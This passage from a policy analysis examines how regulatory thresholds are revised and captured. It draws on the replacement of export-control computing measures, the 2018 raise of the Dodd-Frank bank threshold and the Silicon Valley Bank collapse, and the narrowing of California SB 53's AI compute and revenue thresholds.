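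The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. Vector processors had a weight of 0.9 and ordinary processors 0.3, so a computer reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations a second if it used vector processors and 2.5 trillion if it used ordinary ones. The bureau expected 90% fewer licence applications for powerful computers, but that meant only about six fewer in six months, because very few computers still needed a licence under the old measure.

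Congress apparently never passed the statute Commerce had said it needed. The defence act still refers to composite theoretical performance, and the U.S. Code lists no amendment to that section after October 2000. The government instead reported the new formula to Congress under its existing power to set a new level. If Congress never passed the statute, the belief that the law had to change first may have delayed the new formula by several years.

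Replacing a measure can take much longer than raising a limit, which matters if AI laws should measure something other than training compute. Officials could raise the MTOPS limit in months, but they took about a decade to replace MTOPS after researchers had called it a poor benchmark. They spent some of that time finding a better formula and agreeing on it with other countries. A legislature that expects training compute to become a poor measure could shorten the wait by expressly letting the regulator replace the measure as well as the threshold, as the EU has partly done.

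International agreement still delayed updates under the new formula. The Wassenaar members agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the president's report went to Congress only in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. A later increase went faster, with an agreement in 2015 and a report to Congress in June 2016. Acting alone was quicker, but it gave American exporters an advantage when the US raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS and the other members' limits stayed at 28,000.

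The 2006 rule also corrected a number that officials had "repeatedly overlooked." A provision from the 1990s exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a requirement to notify Congress about certain exports to countries that supported terrorism. Officials did not update that figure as the main limit rose past 500, so the provision ended up exempting computers that the controls no longer covered.

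Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois already repeat the same figures. If other rules adopt them too, for instance in government contracts or insurance, somebody will have to keep a list of every copy. It would be simpler for later rules to refer to the definition in one statute instead of repeating the number.

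## Do the regulated firms steer the revisions?

Lobbying before a revision isn't enough to show capture, because the firms may be right. Three questions help to tell capture from correction:

- Who asked for the change, and did they include anyone with nothing to gain?
- What evidence did officials have when they decided, and did any of it come from outside the industry?
- Did the change go further than that evidence supported?

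The best-documented case is the Dodd-Frank bank threshold, which Congress raised from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked for a higher threshold, collapsed in 2023 with $209 billion in assets.

### What the $50 billion line required

During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the US government rescued several large financial firms because it feared that one collapse would cause others. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the Federal Reserve to apply stricter rules to every bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, a report for Congress from December 2017, a bank above the line had to:

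- go through a yearly stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimated its losses in an imagined recession;
- submit a yearly capital plan, and stop paying dividends if the Federal Reserve rejected it;
- write a "living will" explaining how to wind the bank up without a government rescue;
- hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive heavy withdrawals;
- employ a chief risk officer.

In June 2017, 38 banks and US arms of foreign banks were above the threshold, from JPMorgan Chase with $2.6 trillion to CIT Group with $50 billion.

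The Federal Reserve didn't treat all banks above $50 billion in assets alike. For example, its full liquidity rule covered only banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and the others followed a lighter version. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, pointed out that crossing $50 billion only began the Federal Reserve's analysis of a bank, which weakened the case for moving the threshold.

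The Federal Reserve could also have raised the line itself for some rules, if a council of financial regulators recommended it. This power covered living wills, reports on credit exposure and limits on lending to a single counterparty. It didn't cover the most demanding requirements, which were capital plans, liquidity rules and the Federal Reserve's stress tests. The council and the Federal Reserve never used the power, so anyone who wanted a higher line had to go to Congress.

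### Who asked for a higher line

Banks near the threshold were the first to ask for a higher one. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, urged senators to raise it. His bank had about $40 billion in assets and was growing towards the threshold. Becker argued that the bank posed no systemic risk and that the new rules would divert money from lending to young companies. Silicon Valley Bank spent more than half a million dollars on federal lobbying over the next three years.

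Richard Shelby, then chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called the threshold arbitrary. He also complained that banks had little reason to become safer because there was no clear way out of the stricter rules.

Some of the support came from outside the banks. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its rule-writing after the crisis, suggested in 2014 that Congress raise the threshold to about $100 billion. Barney Frank, the former congressman whose name is on the act, also wanted a higher figure. Frank is less independent because he joined the board of Signature Bank in 2015, though he said he had held the view before then.

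Evidence also supported the request. Regulators' scores for large banks combine 12 indicators of how much damage a failure would do worldwide, and a score above 130 marks a bank as globally important. At the end of 2015, JPMorgan Chase scored 464 and Zions, with $60 billion in assets, scored 3. Eight banks scored above 130, the next highest scored 56, and half of the banks the Congressional Research Service listed scored below 15.

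These scores were a good reason to raise the threshold, but they didn't show where to set it. Capital One had $334 billion in assets and scored 20, while State Street had $245 billion and scored 148. The Congressional Research Service found no natural cut-off at which banks became systemically important. The scores also measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is. None of the 12 indicators measures how much of a bank's funding comes from uninsured deposits, which customers have reason to withdraw if they fear the bank will fail.

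### The 2018 Act and the 2019 rules

Congress raised the threshold in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which the Senate passed 67 to 31 with support from both parties.

| Assets | Banks in June 2017 | Stricter rules after the Act |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | 5 | Only the duty to have a risk committee |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | 21 | Periodic stress tests by the Federal Reserve, and other rules if it chooses to apply them |
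| Over $250 billion | 12 | All of them, automatically |

State Street was in the middle group by size, but it stayed under all the rules because the Act kept them for globally important banks. The Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks* shows that many of the government's emergency powers, such as early intervention in a struggling bank, also became automatic only at $250 billion in assets.

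The increase was much larger than needed to keep up with inflation or economic growth. Prices rose about 15% between 2010 and 2018, and nominal GDP rose a little under 40%. A threshold that tracked prices would have reached about $58 billion, and one that tracked GDP about $69 billion. The new automatic threshold was two and a half times Tarullo's figure. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, judged that the Act would slightly increase the small chance of a large bank failing.

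But Congress let the Federal Reserve apply any of the stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. If the Federal Reserve had used that power fully, the result would have been close to what Tarullo wanted.

In October 2019, the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories and gave the lightest rules to most of those with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. It stress-tested these banks every two years instead of every year, and no longer required them to run their own tests or write living wills for the holding company. Most of them no longer had to meet the standard liquidity ratios. Lael Brainard, the only governor who voted against the rules, had warned that the benefits didn't justify the added risk.

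Judged by the three questions, the 2018 change looks like a correction that went too far. Independent experts wanted a higher threshold, and public data supported raising it. But nobody appears to have produced evidence for setting it at $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve then relaxed the rules for banks below that threshold when it didn't have to. Banks had pressed for lighter rules, but the Federal Reserve's leaders at the time also believed in them, and the public record isn't enough to separate the two influences.

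### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank passed $50 billion in assets in 2017, shortly before the Act removed most of the requirements that would have applied at that size. It had $71 billion at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later. Most of its customers were technology companies and their investors, whose accounts held far more than deposit insurance covered. The bank put much of their money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

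On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss on a bond sale and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. Regulators closed Signature Bank two days later. The government then guaranteed every deposit at both banks, using an exception reserved for failures that threaten the wider financial system, so Becker's assurance about systemic risk had been wrong.

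In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review that compared the rules the bank faced with those it would have faced without the 2018 Act and the rules that followed:

| Requirement | Rules in force in March 2023 | Older rules |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every two years, first in 2024 | Every year, first in 2020 |
| Stress tests run by the bank | None | Twice a year |
| Internal test of liquidity | Quarterly | Monthly |
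| Liquidity coverage ratio | None | Full version |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | Bank could leave them out of its capital | Bank had to count them |

The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money it would expect to flow out in 30 days of market stress. Under the full version, the ratio must be at least 100%. The Federal Reserve estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's ratio would have been about 91% in December 2022, a shortfall of $8 billion, and 83% in February 2023, a shortfall of $14 billion. The ratio would have been below 100% in every month from March 2022, so the bank would have known of a shortfall months before the run.

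It is less clear that closing the gap would have saved the bank. A shortfall of $14 billion at 83% implies that the rule assumed outflows of about $80 billion over 30 days, but customers tried to take out $142 billion in two days. It also implies that the bank already held about $66 billion in liquid assets. That was more than the first day's withdrawals, but the bank couldn't turn enough of the assets into cash in time. The older rule's requirement to practise selling such assets might therefore have helped more than the extra $14 billion.

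The shortfall also depended on more than the threshold Congress had raised. Under the old rules, the bank would have faced the full ratio because its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020. Regulators had written that foreign-exposure test, and they dropped it in 2019. The $50 billion threshold alone would have brought only the lighter version of the ratio. The bank would have passed a similar version, set at 70% of full strength, in every month the Federal Reserve checked. The review cautions that the bank might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the full rule.

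#### The case that the line mattered little

*A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, accepts the review's criticism of the bank's managers and supervisors. But it disputes the blame placed on the 2018 reform and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises.

Several findings in the review support part of this argument. Counting the losses on bonds available for sale would have cut the bank's main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% it needed to pay dividends freely. The bank had failed its own liquidity test, which the lighter rules still required, and supervisors hadn't made it fix the problem quickly. It had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's stress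 tests in those years used recession scenarios with falling interest rates, so an earlier test would probably have missed the bank's main weakness.

The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also focused on supervision. It recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess future risks as well as financial indicators.

Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Federal Reserve review's conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The effects of the rules are also hard to separate from those of supervision, because the Federal Reserve found that the lighter regime had encouraged less assertive supervision. The bank's failure is therefore good evidence that the change weakened oversight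 of a risky bank, but much weaker evidence that the change caused the collapse.

#### The rules since then

In July 2023 regulators proposed stricter capital rules for all banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The rules would have made these banks count the kind of bond losses that Silicon Valley Bank left out of its capital. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and the regulators never finalized it.

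The older liquidity rules don't appear to have returned for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size, and the 2018 Act's thresholds remain in force. Several proposals from 2026 would push bank thresholds up again by indexing them to economic growth.

### What economists have measured

Banks change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds*, found that banks just below the act's $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds slowed their growth and charged more for loans.

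In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), Alvero, Ando and Xiao used this behaviour to estimate what the rules cost. Without a threshold, the number of banks should fall smoothly as size increases. If an unusual number sit just below a threshold, some must be limiting their growth, and the size of the bulge shows how much they would pay to avoid crossing. The estimated costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. An official acting in good faith may therefore raise a threshold too far by relying on what firms say about compliance costs.

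The effect of lobbying is harder to measure. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2012) found that mortgage lenders that lobbied more on lending rules made riskier loans before the crisis and did worse during it. Lobbying may not have caused this, but the firms pressing hardest for lighter rules may be the ones that most need regulating. No study seems to isolate how much lobbying contributed to the $250 billion figure. It was a single decision, and bankers, regulators and politicians all wanted some increase.

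AI developers have a similar reason to stay just below a threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* mentions observers who worry that SB 53's thresholds create a regulatory cliff. Staying small is expensive for a bank, but a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26 loses very little of the model's ability. If many developers report totals just under 10^26, regulators could use that clustering to estimate the cost of the duties without relying on developers' own estimates. But they would need reliable compute figures for models below the threshold, which the law doesn't require.

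### How California narrowed SB 53

SB 53's drafting took months instead of years, and the public record shows what changed better than who wanted it.

The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine a "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis of 16 July that the attorney general could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier, and would need new legislation to cover smaller ones or those well behind it. The attorney general could therefore have raised the compute threshold to 10^27 or added a test of abilities, but couldn't have covered the forty-person laboratory company.

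The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million, so that start-ups would not have to comply. Nine days earlier, Anthropic, which would be subject to the law, had used the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. By 2 September the threshold was $500 million, but the attorney general still had the power to change the definition, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Lawmakers removed that power in amendments dated 5 September and gave the Department of Technology its advisory role instead.

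In a second analysis, dated 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed both changes among those made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers had also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

#### The attorney general's power

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had objected to this power in July. They argued that the attorney general should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who had to comply, and that major policy decisions belonged to the legislature. They also pointed out that the bill allowed yearly updates but did not require them. They suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might work better, but did not recommend one.

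The objection was partly reasonable. The attorney general's office isn't a technical body, and the same letter said the law needed to adapt as the science changed. But nobody could show that an attorney general would misuse the power, because none had ever held it. Lawmakers could have met the objection by keeping the power and giving themselves a chance to block each new definition.

The groups got most of what they wanted on this point, because no regulator can now change the definitions. Of all the changes to SB 53's thresholds, this one looks most like capture, because an interested party asked for it and it moved the law away from the legislature's stated aim of tracking the frontier.

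#### The revenue line

The same groups didn't ask for a higher revenue line in the letters the committee reproduced. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. In September they complained that the $500 million line left out dangerous models from small companies, and they gave DeepSeek as an example. Large companies have a commercial reason to say this, since they would prefer smaller rivals to follow the same rules.

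The effect of the change depends on the developer's size, because lawmakers also created lighter duties for developers below the size threshold. The table shows what a company with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to publish under each version.

| Company's yearly revenue | July, as the committee amended it | 2 September | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Nothing | Nothing | A basic transparency report |
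| $300 million | Full safety documents | Nothing | A basic transparency report |
| $2 billion | Full safety documents | Full safety documents | Full safety documents |

The final law requires less of mid-sized companies than the July version did, and more of the smallest. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the higher threshold narrowed the group of developers with full duties. But few if any companies fell between the old and new thresholds at the time. San Francisco Public Press reported that the law covered five firms, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and the only two models that Epoch AI had placed above 10^26 came from that group, so the change matters more for future developers.

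Lawmakers discussed that risk before they voted. In CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asks about dangerous actors with less than $500 million in revenue. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replies that lawmakers are striking a balance and don't want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on Google or OpenAI.

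#### Why nobody can say who asked

Adam Billen of Encode, a group that sponsored the bill, told the same hearing that the last amendments came from talks with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that technology companies, safety experts, academics and advocacy groups took part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener spoke to TechNet, one of the trade groups. But when the newspaper asked who had requested each edit, Wiener's staff said they couldn't answer.

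A later article, San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that the committee cited a legal exemption to withhold any records of its direct communication with Wiener's office. Wiener said in November that he couldn't recall key details of the late changes.

The origin of the $500 million figure therefore remains unknown. It could be a sensible way to protect start-ups or a concession to a particular company. The published documents contain no analysis of why $500 million is better than $100 million or $250 million. California could make future revisions easier to judge by publishing, with each amendment to a threshold, who requested it, what evidence they gave and which companies it would exempt.

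### Why the pressure is mostly upward

Inflation and bigger training runs push more firms over a fixed threshold every year. The newly covered firms know the law applies to them, can calculate what it will cost them, and can pay lobbyists to seek a higher threshold. French and German officials pressed for a higher EU threshold on behalf of such companies in 2025.

No comparable group pushes for lowering a threshold. If a company like the forty-person laboratory firm builds a dangerous model, the public is at risk but doesn't know it yet, and the company has good reason to keep quiet. A legislator who proposes a lower threshold makes enemies among the companies that would have to comply, and can't name anyone the change would save.

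The asymmetry appears even when an agency wants a lower threshold. In March 2025 the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau lowered the threshold for reporting cash transactions from $10,000 to $200 for money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in parts of the border region with Mexico. Some of the businesses sued, and judges blocked the order for several of them. The bureau later raised the threshold to $1,000.

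Pressure from firms makes an upward revision more likely, but it doesn't guarantee one. Banks have wanted a higher nationwide cash-report limit for decades without getting one, and Congress left the merger threshold alone for 24 years. When an outdated threshold helps firms, they can defend it by doing nothing. Companies that sell private offerings, for example, have no reason to ask for a stricter accredited-investor test.

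AI companies also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would create "a level playing field" with rivals that might otherwise cut back on safety. The trade groups' complaint about small, risky developers is consistent with this motive, since a company already above every threshold loses nothing when a smaller rival has to comply. Nonprofit groups, including the bill's three sponsors, also campaign for wider coverage. A lower threshold therefore has some paid advocates, but the large companies among them would probably choose one that covers their competitors, which may not be the one that covers the most dangerous development.

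Companies will have more reason to fight over SB 53's definitions if California adds independent testing, shutdown orders or caps on computing power for self-improving AI.

### Whether a formula escapes the pressure

A formula mostly moves the lobbying to its design, as the bank lobbyists' requests about the index and starting date showed.

The formulas proposed for AI also move the threshold in the direction most firms prefer. Neither a price index nor a relative threshold would ever lower the number to keep up with better algorithms.

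Replacing the numerical threshold with case-by-case designation would move the disputes to the courts. Under Dodd-Frank, regulators have designated four large financial firms that aren't banks. By 2017 a judge had overturned the designation of MetLife, an insurer, and regulators had withdrawn two others. The House bill that would have replaced the $50 billion threshold with designation could have produced many more such disputes.

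Lawmakers could instead write a formula that lowers the threshold over time. If a statute divided a threshold of 10^26 by three each year, the law would cover the forty-person company after three years. The law's coverage would then grow if lawmakers did nothing, and any developer that wanted relief would have to ask for it in public and explain why its models were safe.

Such a formula would soon cover many harmless models too, so legislators would face heavy pressure to suspend it. The pressure would be weaker if the falling threshold triggered only incident reporting, because a company covered by mistake would have little to gain from campaigning against it.
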